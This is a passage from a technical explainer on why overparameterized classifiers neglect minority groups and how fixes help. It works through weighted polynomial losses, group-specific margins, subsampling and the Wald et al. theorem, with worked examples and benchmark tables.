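Here δ is the allowed probability of failure and C is a large constant. If α = 1 and the weight on the smaller class is between τ³/2 and 2τ³, the test error is at most exp(−c n‖μ‖⁴/(τd)), with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound goes to zero whenever ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4), however unequal the classes are. Under the same assumptions, with Gaussian noise, the max-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 once τ exceeds a constant times √n‖μ‖²/√d. All of that error comes from the smaller class, so the classifier misclassifies at least a quarter of that class's new examples.

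The recommended weight for the smaller class is the cube of the usual weight τ, the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's. When the inputs are nearly perpendicular, an example's contribution to w is roughly proportional to its score sᵢ, and the squared norm needed to produce these scores is proportional to Σsᵢ². Minimising Σωᵢ/sᵢ for a fixed norm, where ωᵢ is each example's weight, then makes sᵢ proportional to the cube root of ωᵢ. For the two classes to contribute equally, each example of the smaller class must contribute τ times as much as one of the larger, which requires a weight of τ³. The usual weight of τ would multiply its contribution by only the cube root of τ, about 2.1 for a ratio of 9.

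The signal assumption is demanding, since with 100 examples it requires ‖μ‖² to be well over 10,000. But the effect seems to occur without it. In a simulation with 100 examples in a million dimensions, ‖μ‖² was only about 1,030, and a weight of τ³ still gave the lowest test error at every imbalance tested. The max-margin classifier and the unweighted version of the new loss both did badly.

Wang and colleagues then trained image networks beyond the point where they fit every training example. They used a cats-and-dogs dataset with ten times as many cats as dogs, and 2% of the CelebA training set, which left only 33 examples in the smallest group. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs with α = 1, on test sets with classes or groups of equal size. The "raised" weights are the usual weights raised to the power 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA.

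| Weights | Cats/dogs, cross-entropy | Cats/dogs, polynomial | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Usual | 57.8 | 60.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Raised | 57.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, has the same exponential tail as the logistic loss. Weights never helped it here, whereas the polynomial loss improved with every increase in the weights. Without weights, the polynomial loss was worse than cross-entropy, so the gain comes from combining it with weights. The gain is modest, and stopping the weighted cross-entropy network early gave 84.9% on CelebA, higher than any entry in the table.

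### Different required scores for different groups

A more direct way to give the minority a larger margin is to write it into the max-margin problem:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ m for minority examples and yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for majority examples.

The original version, the cost-sensitive support vector machine, sets the required score by class. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) extended it to groups. Any separable dataset has a solution for every positive m, since scaling up a separating w raises all its scores. The solution labels every training example correctly.

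Their vector-scaling loss leads gradient descent to this solution. For an example in group g with score s, the loss is

ω_g log(1 + e^(ι_g − Δ_g s)).

The loss contains an ordinary weight ω_g, an amount ι_g added inside the exponent, and a factor Δ_g that multiplies the score s. At large scores it is close to e^(−(Δ_g s − ι_g − ln ω_g)), so ω_g and ι_g only shift the score by a fixed amount and have no effect in the limit, while Δ_g still does. Kini and colleagues proved that if one minimises the loss over all w up to a given length and then lets that length grow, the direction of the minimising w converges to that of the solution to the problem above, with required scores in proportion to 1/Δ_g. Setting the minority's Δ_g to a fifth of the majority's therefore requires five times the score on the minority.

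The factor has the opposite effect at the start of training. When all scores are zero and ι_g is zero, an example's contribution to the gradient for w is proportional to ω_gΔ_g, so a minority example with Δ_g = 1/5 contributes a fifth as much as a majority one. A larger ω_g or ι_g for the minority can make up for this. In a simulation by Kini and colleagues, adding these terms reduced the error orders of magnitude faster, although they don't affect the limit.

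### The 1,000-point example with unequal margins

Take the 1,000-point example again, with its 900 majority points, 100 minority points and spurious feature of ±5, but require a score of 5 on minority points and keep 1 on majority points. Only the last term of the squared norm changes:

‖w‖² = p² + q²/25 + 900(1 − p − q)²/1,800 + 100(5 − p + q)²/1,800.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

14p + 4q = 7

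p + 1.34q = 0.5

and the solution is p = 0.5 and q = 0. The contribution of the spurious feature falls from 0.610 to exactly zero, and that of the invariant feature rises from 0.183 to 0.5. Every new point, majority or minority, now scores 0.5 on the correct side.

The spurious feature gets zero weight because the majority and minority groups pull on it equally hard in opposite directions. A point's pull is proportional to the score that the noise weights have to supply for it, which is 0.5 for a majority point and 4.5 for a minority point. The total is therefore 450 for each group (900 × 0.5 and 100 × 4.5). When the required score was 1 for every point, the totals were 187 for the majority and 143 for the minority, so the majority's pull was stronger.

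The tradeoff is a smaller minimum margin. The squared norm rises from 0.183 to 1.5, so majority points are now 0.82 from the boundary, down from 2.34, while minority points are 4.08 away.

| Required minority score m | Invariant part p | Spurious part q | New majority point, p + q | New minority point, p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.183 | 0.610 | 0.793 | −0.427 |
| 3 | 0.341 | 0.305 | 0.646 | 0.037 |
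| 5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 9 | 0.817 | −0.610 | 0.207 | 1.427 |
| 12 | 1.055 | −1.067 | −0.012 | 2.122 |

With any m between about 2.8 and 11.8, the classifier labels all new points correctly. Above that range, it relies so heavily on the reversed background that it misclassifies the majority.

The best m equals the spurious feature's scale only by coincidence. With q = 0 the scale no longer matters, and m = 5 would cancel the spurious feature at any B. The best m does depend on how easy memorising is. If the noise has squared length L, the m that cancels the spurious feature is 9 − 8p, with p = 1,800/(L + 1,800). As L grows, this m approaches 9, the ratio of the group sizes.

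Reweighting a polynomial loss can produce the same classifier. With α = 1, a weight of 225 on each minority point gives exactly p = 0.5 and q = 0, up to the length of w. New minority points are classified correctly only when the weight exceeds about 67, so the usual weight of 9 is far too small. A weight of 9³ = 729 is more than needed to match that classifier, but it still classifies everything correctly.

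Unequal margins also help when memorising isn't the cause of the failure. In the example with partly hidden animals, requiring a score of 10 on the minority group recovers the classifier that uses only shape.

### A guarantee with spurious features

The theorem of Kini and colleagues identifies the limit but doesn't show whether that limit has a low error when there are spurious features. Behnia and colleagues bounded the worst-group error for their Gaussian model, using an exponential form of the vector-scaling loss. Let R be the sum of the squared lengths of the invariant and spurious means. They assume that the spurious mean is at most as long as the invariant one, and that d is at least a constant times both Rn and n² log n. They also require each Δ_g to be within a factor of two of its group's share of the training set, and ω_g and ι_g to offset the weak pull at the start of training.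 Then, with high probability, the worst-group error is at most the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds cR/√d, where c is a constant. This bound goes to zero if R grows faster than √d, and the group sizes don't appear in it.

In a 9-to-1 dataset, these shares correspond to a required score of about 9 on the minority, which is also the value the example approaches when memorising is easy. As in the example, every training point ends up with exactly its required score.

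Behnia and colleagues proved that the popular logit-adjusted loss, which uses only the additive term ι_g, can fail. Their example of the gap between this loss and the vector-scaling loss contains an error, because it sets n = d^(1/8) and the ratio of majority to minority examples to d^(5/16), which leaves less than one minority example. But their bounds separate the losses at other settings, such as n = d^(1/4), R = d^0.6 and a ratio of d^0.225, with equally strong invariant and spurious features. In their simulation with 200 examples, the error stayed high with the logit-adjusted loss as the dimension grew, but fell almost to zero with the vector-scaling loss.

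### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Kini and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for 300 passes. Wang and colleagues tested several of the same methods on their small version of CelebA, with more tuning than in the comparison above. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) at the end of training.

| Method | Waterbirds (Kini and colleagues) | CelebA subset (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
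| Cross-entropy | 68.1 | 43.1 |
| Cross-entropy, reweighted | – | 43.1 |
| Additive term only | 70.1 | – |
| Multiplicative factor only | 75.4 | – |
| Vector-scaling loss | 76.7 | 51.3 |
| Polynomial loss, raised weights | – | 53.3 |
| Group DRO | 75.2 | 60.4 |
| Group DRO with vector scaling | 78.9 | 58.2 |
| Group DRO with polynomial loss | – | 66.5 |

Both fixes improve on cross-entropy, and on Waterbirds most of the gain comes from the multiplicative factor, as the theory predicts. But on CelebA their worst-group accuracy is little better than chance, and subsampling outperforms every other method in the table at 72.1%, though its results varied widely between runs.

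Group DRO did better than the limit theorems suggest. It still beat ordinary training by 7 points on Waterbirds and 17 on CelebA, even though the CelebA networks had fitted all their training data. Evidently, a network can fit its training data without having reached the limit. The cats-and-dogs results also call for caution, because the full vector-scaling loss was sensitive to its settings. It got 58.6% with settings near those that Kini and colleagues had published, and 69.3% after Wang and colleagues searched more widely. The additive term alone reached 66.9%, while the multiplicative factor alone reached 60.2%, hardly different from plain cross-entropy.

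### What the adjustment needs to know

Setting a separate margin for each group requires knowing the group of every training example. For cows and camels, someone has to have thought of the background as a possible shortcut and recorded it for each photograph. Class labels aren't enough, because a higher required score for all cows applies equally to cows on grass and cows on sand. The polynomial loss also requires group labels when its weights depend on the group. The margin-control losses of Puli and colleagues and the whitening of Holstege and colleagues don't require group labels in training. None of these methods requires the group of a new example at test time.

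One also has to choose the size of the adjustment, and group sizes are only a rough guide. For Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues used a rule of thumb that requires a score about 3.4 times as high in the smallest group as in the largest, although the largest group is about 60 times the size of the smallest. In the 1,000-point example, the best value depends on the length of the noise, which is easy to write down there but not for a neural network. In practice, people try several values and compare them on validation data, which then need group labels too.

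## Discarding majority data

Subsampling randomly deletes examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest one. It also requires group labels, but it has no weight or required score to tune.

### Removing constraints

Deleting an example removes its constraint from the max-margin problem, whereas reweighting leaves every constraint in place. The deletion changes the solution only if the example was a support vector. In the four-point dataset, the cows on grass are all copies of one point, so we could delete all but one of them without moving the boundary.

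In the 1,000-point example, every point is a support vector, because the noise weights bring each training score to exactly 1. Suppose we keep 100 of the 900 majority points and all 100 minority points. The squared norm becomes

‖w‖² = p² + q²/25 + 100(1 − p − q)²/1,800 + 100(1 − p + q)²/1,800.

This formula gives the same value for q and −q, so the spurious contribution q is zero at the minimum. The derivative with respect to p is zero when 9p = 1 − p, so p = 0.1. Every new point now scores 0.1 on the correct side, whereas new minority points scored −0.427 before. Removing constraints can't narrow the best margin, and here it widens from 2.34 to 3.16.

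Deleting only some of the excess majority points may not be enough. In the same calculation with other numbers, new minority points get a positive score only if about 140 or fewer majority points remain. With 200, the classifier still gets all the new minority points wrong.

Requiring a score of 5 on minority points also brought q to zero, but it left new points with a score of 0.5, compared with 0.1 after subsampling. The difference matters when the noise in new points is nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the noise in training points. With 100,000 noise features, the noise would shift a new point's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.04 after subsampling and 0.15 with unequal margins. The classifier would misclassify about one new point in 150 after subsampling and about one in 2,300 with unequal margins.

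### Results on CelebA and Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues tested subsampling on the datasets where reweighting had failed for large models. On CelebA they kept 1,387 photographs from each of the four groups, which together made up 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on these photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted model, which was the narrowest network, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

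Subsampling Waterbirds left 4.6% of the data, and large models trained on that subset again did at least about as well as the best reweighted small models. Subsampling also reversed the effect of model size, so larger models had lower worst-group error.

Sagawa and colleagues argue that deleting majority examples can help because a classifier that relies on the invariant feature then has less to memorise. Their explanation depends on the data having noise features, but deleting majority examples can also help when there are only one or two features.

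### Why large groups have more extreme examples

In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) start from the geometry of a max-margin boundary with score w·x + b, where the intercept b lets the boundary lie away from the origin. With a single feature, the boundary is halfway between the camel with the highest value and the cow with the lowest, and no other example affects it. With more features, each class has a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all its examples. The boundary cuts the shortest line segment between the two hulls in half, at a right angle.

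A larger group usually contains more extreme examples. Let U(n) be the value that a random draw exceeds with probability 1/n. On average, one of n draws exceeds U(n), so it is a good guide to the largest draw. How fast U(n) grows with n depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly large values become rare.

| Group size n | Standard normal | Exponential with mean 1 | Uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 |
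|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33 | 4.61 | 0.4900 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 6.91 | 0.4990 |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 9.21 | 0.4999 |

The normal and exponential extremes keep growing, while the uniform extreme runs into a fixed limit.

Suppose we have 10,000 camels and 100 cows, with a single feature that has a mean of −4 for camels and +4 for cows, plus standard normal noise. The most cow-like camel is then at about −4 + 3.72 = −0.28, and the least cow-like cow is at about 4 − 2.33 = 1.67. The boundary lies halfway between them, at 0.70. In general it shifts towards the smaller class by about

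½(U(n_maj) − U(n_min)).

A new cow is misclassified if its noise is below −3.30, which happens for about 0.05% of cows. A boundary at zero would misclassify only 0.003%. If we keep just 100 camels, the most cow-like camel is typically at about −1.67, and the boundary returns to roughly zero. Chance differences between the two extremes still move the boundary, typically by a little under 0.2 in either direction, which raises the error of the worse class to about 0.007%.

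For large normal samples, the shift with all the data is approximately ln(n_maj/n_min)/(2√(2 ln n_min)), or 0.76 in this case. The chance variation after subsampling is about 1/(2√(2 ln n_min)). Subsampling therefore helps when ln(n_maj/n_min) is well above 1.

Chaudhuri and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian classes whose means move just far enough apart, as the sample grows, to keep the data separable. The constants are again far from practical. With γ, one of the theorem's allowances for failure, set to 0.1, the majority must be more than about 30,000 times the size of the minority before the bounds show that the full-data boundary is further off than the subsampled one. The ratio must exceed about 10²² before they show that the error is higher too.

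Standard bounds on generalisation error can't explain why deleting data helps. They limit the error of the worst classifier that fits the training data, and deleting examples only lets more classifiers fit.

### Four groups and two features

When the groups are unbalanced, the extreme examples affect the direction of the boundary instead of its intercept. Chaudhuri and colleagues centre the four groups at (yμ, aψ), where μ is the strength of the invariant feature and ψ is the strength of the spurious one, and add the same circular noise around each centre. A group of n examples roughly fills a disc of radius R, which is about U(n). Since U(n) grows with n, the majority groups fill larger discs.

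Let w have length 1, with weight v on the invariant feature and s on the spurious one. The nearest majority and minority examples are at distances of about

vμ + sψ − R_maj and vμ − sψ − R_min.

At s = 0, the majority examples are closer to the boundary because their discs are larger. Raising s moves the boundary away from them and towards the minority. The margin is widest when the two distances are equal, at

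s = (R_maj − R_min)/(2ψ),

unless it reaches the best direction for the majority alone before that.

With μ = 4, ψ = 3, 10,000 examples in each majority group and 100 in each minority group, s is 0.23 and v is 0.97. The classifier misclassifies about 0.07% of new minority examples, compared with 0.003% for one that uses only the invariant feature. Subsampling makes the radii roughly equal and reduces s to about zero.

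This is a case of the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, caused here by the majority's extreme examples. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that if the distribution's R_maj − R_min is at least 2ψ, plus some small terms, the max-margin direction converges to the one that would be best if the minority didn't exist.

That condition holds only for a fairly weak spurious feature. In their Gaussian illustration, when each minority group has √n_maj examples, the spurious feature's weight can be at most about 12% of the invariant feature's. This brings the average new minority example only about 2% closer to the boundary. Extremes can multiply the minority's error rate, but the error stays small because data with so few features are separable only if the classes are far apart. Extremes alone therefore can't explain the worst-group errors of 40% and 59% that Sagawa and colleagues measured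 in 2019.

### Distributions without tails

If the noise has a fixed limit, even a small group contains examples close to that limit, so the majority's extra examples barely move the boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the max-margin direction then converges to the invariant classifier without subsampling, as long as the difference between the groups' extremes becomes negligible relative to ψ.

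For unbalanced classes with one uniform feature, subsampling does not change the typical error. The distance from the limit to the largest of n draws is roughly exponential with mean 1/n. With all the data, the majority's distance is negligible, so the boundary is off by half the minority's distance. After subsampling, the boundary is off by half the difference between two such distances. The size of that difference has the same exponential distribution as a single distance, so the average error is as large as before. In the paper's corollary for this case, the subsampled boundary is at least as bad as the full-data one with probability at least about 1/16.

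In their abstract, Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the benefit of subsampling to "heavy tails", but their theorems cover normal and exponential distributions, which statisticians call light-tailed. They did not analyse distributions such as the Pareto, whose extremes grow much faster and vary much more from sample to sample.

### Extremes in image features

To test the theory on real data, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on all of Waterbirds or CelebA, then froze its 2,048-number representation and retrained only the last layer on balanced groups. They repeated the comparison with the four principal components that explain about 99% of the variance. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

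| Dataset and features | Worst group, all data | Worst group, balanced | Average, all data | Average, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 2,048 features | 63 | 88 | 89 | 93 |
| Waterbirds, 4 components | 66 | 89 | 88 | 94 |
| CelebA, 2,048 features | 36 | 83 | 95 | 91 |
| CelebA, 4 components | 40 | 83 | 95 | 90 |

The gain is about the same with four components as with 2,048, so a linear classifier doesn't need thousands of noise features to neglect the minority. But the network had already learned its representation from the unbalanced data, and may have memorised minority examples in the process. The four components may also fail to separate the training set. In that case, ordinary training would neglect the minority because it contributes little to the average loss, not because of extremes.

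Chaudhuri and colleagues also plotted the leading features and found that the groups don't look uniform. This is consistent with their explanation, but they don't measure how far the majority's extremes move the boundary.

### Unbalanced classes without a spurious feature

Two theories from 2025 study class imbalance in high dimensions, where noise can cause large errors. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, use classes with perpendicular means and Gaussian noise. When the number of dimensions is very large compared with the number of examples, every example becomes a support vector with nearly the same influence. With two classes and no intercept, the max-margin classifier is then approximately

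w = (sum of the minority examples) − (sum of the majority examples).

A new minority example shares its mean with n_min of the terms, so its average score is proportional to n_min. Noise from all n_min + n_maj terms also affects the score, and its standard deviation grows with √(n_min + n_maj). If k measures the strength of the signal, the minority error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

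k·n_min/√(n_min + n_maj).

With k = 0.3, 100 minority examples and 900 majority examples, the minority error is about 17%. Cutting the majority to 100 examples lowers it to 1.7%, because 800 of the noise terms disappear. Keeping all 900 and choosing the best required score for each class lowers the worst-class error to 0.2%. In Mor and Carmon's approximation, discarding data never helps once these scores are well chosen. But no amount of majority data would bring the error below 0.13%, because the minority mean would still be uncertain.

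In the same limit, ordinary max-margin training does even worse if the classifier learns an intercept along with its weights, with worst-class error approaching 100%. The formulas closely matched simulations in 100,000 dimensions and predicted the results of kernel classifiers on image features fairly well, but they only partly matched the results of fine-tuning a whole network.

In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) study the case where the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. They prove that training scores have the same distribution as the scores of new examples, except that the classifier raises every training score below the margin to the margin. This increase is the part of the fit that doesn't carry over to new data. The norm available for raising scores is limited, and the minority has fewer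 scores to raise, so the max-margin boundary moves towards the minority. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a 15% minority, the classifier raised more than half of the minority's scores.

They also find when unequal margins are necessary. Suppose the class means are ±μ, the noise has standard deviation 1 in each of d dimensions, and there are n_min minority examples. If the squared length of μ is much larger than d/n_min, the errors of both classes vanish with equal margins. If it is between √(d/n_min) and d/n_min, equal margins misclassify nearly every new minority example, while suitable unequal margins classify nearly all of both classes correctly. Below √(d/n_min), no choice of margins does better than guessing. Neither threshold depends on the number of majority examples. For 100 minority examples in 10,000 dimensions, d/n_min is 100 and √(d/n_min) is 10, though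 the theorem concerns growth rates and doesn't give exact cut-offs.

Class imbalance is easier to correct than a spurious correlation. Lyu and colleagues show that requiring a larger margin for one class changes the max-margin classifier's intercept but not its direction. Raising the intercept increases every cow's margin and reduces every camel's by the same amount. When the background is spuriously correlated with the class, the underrepresented groups are cows on sand and camels on grass. Raising the intercept helps the cows but hurts the camels, so only a change of direction can help both.

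Class labels are also always available, whereas Mor and Carmon note that spurious features are often hard to define and identify. They add that, in their model, a classifier with well-chosen margins can fit all the training data and still predict every class well. Wald and colleagues proved that this can be impossible when there are spurious correlations.

### The value of the discarded examples

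Discarding data can also create new spurious features. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the label and takes each value half the time. The probability that it has the same value on all n minority examples is 2^(1−n), or 1/16 for five examples. Among 1,000 such features, about 62 would have the same value on all five examples by chance.

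Majority examples help to rule these features out, because a feature that separates the classes perfectly must take one value on every minority example and the opposite value on every majority example. If we keep only five majority examples, about two of the 1,000 features still do this. If we keep 45, the chance that any feature does is negligible. According to the same paper, the benefit of extra majority examples soon diminishes, because severe imbalance makes training harder and biases the learned features towards the majority.

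How much majority data is worth in the worst case is the subject of a theorem by Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*. (Undersampling is another name for subsampling.) They consider inputs between 0 and 1 and assume only that each class's density changes gradually. The excess error is the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error, on test data with equal classes. For any learning method, some pair of distributions makes the expected excess error at least

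1/(600·n_min^(1/3)),

however large the majority is. Unlimited majority data would reveal one class's density exactly, but a classifier also has to know where the other class's density is higher.

A simple method with subsampling achieves the same rate. It discards majority examples until the classes are balanced, divides the interval into K equal bins and predicts the more common label in each. Variation in the densities within a bin causes an error of about 1/K, and the limited number of examples per bin adds an error of about √(K/n_min). Narrower bins reduce the first error but increase the second. The two are equal when K is about n_min^(1/3), so the total error is proportional to 1/n_min^(1/3). With 1,000 examples in each class, the method would use ten bins with about 200 examples each. Halving the error takes eight times as many minority examples.

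Subsampling is therefore optimal in the worst case, up to a constant factor. The constant is loose, since the lower bound for 1,000 minority examples is only 0.017 percentage points. The theorem doesn't rule out better methods for particular problems. In Mor and Carmon's model, for instance, unequal margins do better than subsampling by using the Gaussian structure.

For groups, the result depends on how much the majority and minority inputs overlap. If the overlap is much smaller than n_min/n_maj, subsampling is again optimal up to a constant. If the overlap is larger, majority examples help with inputs that both groups share, and subsampling may waste them.

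Pictures on matching and mismatched backgrounds hardly overlap, which seems to favour subsampling, but the theorem does not assume an invariant feature, which would let a method learn about one group from the other. It assumes only that the label's probability changes gradually with the input, so in the worst case pictures of cows on grass provide almost no information about cows on sand.

In experiments with neural networks, extra majority data improved accuracy little. Chatterji and colleagues started with 2,500 cat images and 500 dog images from CIFAR-10 and trained networks with two loss functions designed for imbalanced data. Adding dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about six percentage points, while adding cats left it unchanged or sometimes lowered it. Adding both, at five cats per dog, raised accuracy by less than two points more than adding dogs alone.

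They also compared published results for subsampling with those of the best alternative method on six benchmarks. The first two rows show test accuracy in per cent under class imbalance, and the others show worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Best alternative | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | 87.8 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, unbalanced | 59.5 | 53.1 |
| CelebA | 86.9 | 85.6 |
| Waterbirds | 87.6 | 89.1 |
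| CivilComments | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| MultiNLI | 78.0 | 68.9 |

On CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, the differences are within the reported uncertainty, even though subsampling discards 97% of CelebA. On MultiNLI, subsampling does nine points worse, probably because sentence pairs with and without negation words have much else in common, so the discarded pairs would have helped the model learn when one sentence follows from another.

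## Failure at any positive margin

Unequal margins and the polynomial loss only change which separating classifier training selects. Wald and colleagues proved that in some settings no choice of loss or weights works if the classifier must separate the data by a fixed positive normalised margin.

### Two environments and two unknown directions

This section uses the Gaussian model introduced at the start, x = yμ_c + θyμ_s + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. Both labels are equally common. The learner trains on N₁ examples from an environment with θ₁ = 1, where the spurious feature has its full strength, and N₂ examples from an environment with a different value θ₂, for a total of N = N₁ + N₂.

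The vectors μ_c and μ_s have lengths r_c and r_s. The invariant direction μ_c is uniformly random, and μ_s is uniformly random among the directions perpendicular to it. The learner receives the environment of each example but not the two directions.

A learning rule here is any procedure that turns the two samples into a weight vector w. It may weight the examples, require different scores in different environments, or run for any length of time. The theorem therefore covers even rules that nobody has invented yet, whereas the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues covers only the max-margin classifier. Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues (2021) had proved in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that ridge regularisation (an L2 penalty) can improve robust performance by avoiding interpolation, which means fitting the data exactly. Their result shows the benefit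 of one alternative and does not cover every separating rule.

### The theorem's three claims

Choose the two sample sizes, which only have to exceed a small minimum, a margin γ of at most 1/(4√N), and a target error ε as small as you like. Choose a θ₂ that is positive, zero or very slightly negative. Then there are values of r_c, r_s, d and σ for which three things hold with high probability:

1. **An invariant classifier is learnable.** Some learning rule finds, from these same training data, a classifier with robust error below ε.
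2. **Separation is attainable.** Some learning rule separates the data with a normalised margin above γ.
3. **Separation rules out robustness.** Any learned classifier that separates the data with a normalised margin above γ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

The third claim would mean little without the other two. If no rule could learn an invariant classifier, separation would not be the cause of the failure. If no classifier reached the margin γ, the third claim would be vacuously true.

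The second claim needs only a simple rule, which multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results. If the inputs are scaled so that σ = 1/√d, each example's noise has a length of about 1, and the normalised margin is the distance to the boundary. With 900 examples, each contributes 1/900 of itself to the average, so its own noise raises its score by about 1/900. The average has a length of about 1/30, because the noise parts of different examples are nearly perpendicular. Dividing 1/900 by 1/30 gives a normalised margin of about 1/30. The theorem allows γ up to a quarter of this, or 1/120.

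The first claim is proved with a rule that works in two stages and doesn't try to separate the data.

### Why memorising brings in the spurious feature

The proof shows that a learner in this model can't memorise the first environment's examples without also picking up the spurious feature. We can write any w of length 1 as a weighted sum of the training inputs plus a remainder:

w = Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ + w_⊥,

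where w_⊥ is perpendicular to every training input.

The remainder, w_⊥, contributes nothing to the score of any training example and almost nothing to w·μ_c or w·μ_s. The training set gives no information about directions outside its span, so the parts of μ_c and μ_s that lie there are equally likely to point in any direction within those d − N dimensions. Any w_⊥ the rule produces will therefore be nearly perpendicular to them.

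**The first environment's N₁ coefficients must have a sum T₁ of about N₁γ or more.** An example's own noise contributes about βᵢ to its score, and the features contribute w·μ_c + θw·μ_s. The theorem limits each feature's squared length to a small constant divided by N, so the invariant feature is too weak to supply a noticeable part of the margin. The spurious feature could supply some of it, but that would only increase the classifier's reliance on that feature, which is the result to be proved. So βᵢ has to supply most of γ on average, which gives the bound on T₁.

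The second environment's coefficients have a sum, T₂, of at most about √N₂. Since w has length 1 and the noise parts are nearly perpendicular, the squares of all the coefficients add up to at most about 1. For example, a hundred numbers whose squares sum to 1 can't sum to more than 10. T₂ is also positive, because the classifier has to separate the second environment's examples.

**The spurious component is then larger than the invariant one.** Each term yᵢxᵢ contains one copy of μ_c. In the first environment it also contains one copy of μ_s, and in the second, θ₂ copies. Adding these up gives

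w·μ_c ≈ r_c²(T₁ + T₂)

w·μ_s ≈ r_s²(T₁ + θ₂T₂).

The classifier's error at θ = −1 is at least one half whenever w·μ_s is at least w·μ_c. Take θ₂ = 0. The comparison is then least favourable to the spurious feature when T₁ is as small as possible and T₂ as large as possible, at N₁γ and √N₂. Even then the spurious component is larger if

r_s²/r_c² ≥ 1 + √N₂/(N₁γ).

The full proof multiplies the right-hand side by a constant of at least 32, to cover the approximations made along the way.

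The margin requirement enters only through T₁. To achieve a margin of γ on 800 examples, w must include a little of each example, which also adds a little of μ_s. The second environment could dilute this by adding μ_c without μ_s, but the limit on the length of w restricts how much it can add. In the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues, the noise has its own coordinates, so a rule given those coordinates could memorise the examples using them alone, whereas here the learner can't tell the noise from the features.

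### The numbers for 800 and 100 examples

Suppose the first environment has 800 examples and the second has 100. The largest γ the theorem allows is 1/120, and the table also gives the requirements for a margin ten times smaller.

| | γ = 1/120 | γ = 1/1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of first-environment coefficients, N₁γ | 6.67 | 0.667 |
| Largest sum of second-environment coefficients, √N₂ | 10 | 10 |
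| 1 + √N₂/(N₁γ) | 2.5 | 16 |
| Required r_s²/r_c², with the constant 32 | 80 | 512 |
| Required r_s/r_c | 8.9 | 22.6 |
| Lower limit on θ₂ | −0.039 | −0.0039 |

The last row comes from the theorem's condition θ₂ > −N₁γ/√(288N₂). When θ₂ is negative, the spurious feature points the wrong way in the second environment, and the learner can use those examples to cancel the copies of μ_s from the first. If the coefficients add up to 6.67 in the first environment and 10 in the second, the copies cancel completely at θ₂ = −0.67. The theorem covers negative θ₂ only down to about a seventeenth of that value.

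Both conditions are much stricter than the argument above requires. When the dimension is very high and the features are very weak, the argument works for squared signal ratios just over 2.5 and 16, instead of 80 and 512, and for θ₂ down to about −0.7 and −0.07. At γ = 1/120, the spurious feature may therefore need to be only about 1.6 times as long as the invariant one, instead of nine times.

Reducing γ tightens both conditions. A classifier that has to achieve a smaller margin can use less of the first environment, so the spurious feature must be stronger to dominate, and less reversal is enough to cancel it.

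### What "arbitrarily small margin" means

For any positive γ, there is a distribution on which every rule with a margin above γ fails. A smaller γ requires a different distribution, with a relatively stronger spurious feature. No single distribution can meet the requirement for every positive γ, since 1 + √N₂/(N₁γ) grows without limit as γ shrinks. The theorem is therefore weaker than the abstract could suggest when it describes the result as covering "any interpolating learning rule (with an arbitrarily small margin)", which is easy to read as a claim that every separating rule fails on the same distribution, however small its margin.

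Another example that is not from the paper shows the difference. The 800 and 100 examples stay the same, and θ₂ = 0, so the spurious feature carries no information in the second environment. Setting r_s² = 1/9,000 and r_c² = 1/720,000 gives the ratio of 80 from the table. There are 200 billion dimensions.

Another rule averages the labelled inputs yx from the second environment and ignores the first. This average contains one copy of μ_c and almost none of μ_s. Its length is about 0.1, nearly all of it from noise. On a new example, the rule's mean score is about 6.2 standard deviations above zero for every θ, so its robust error is below one in a billion.

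This classifier also labels all 900 training examples correctly. It has memorised the 100 from the second environment, and it classifies the 800 from the first the same way it classifies new examples, which it almost never gets wrong. So a learned classifier can both separate the data and be robust, but this one's normalised margin is only about 0.000007, less than a thousandth of 1/120.

A robust learned classifier must keep w·μ_s below w·μ_c, so T₁ can be at most 1/80 of T₁ + T₂, which limits it to about 0.13. The first environment's 800 examples then have an average distance to the boundary of at most about 0.0002, including the two features' contribution. Any learned classifier with a normalised margin above 0.0002 therefore has a robust error of at least one half. Max-margin training reaches a margin of at least 1/30, more than 150 times this limit.

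If the required margin is lowered to 0.000007, which the second-environment rule just achieved, the theorem gives a new distribution in which r_s² is about 57,000 times r_c². With enough dimensions, the same rule is still robust there, but its margin falls well below 0.000007.

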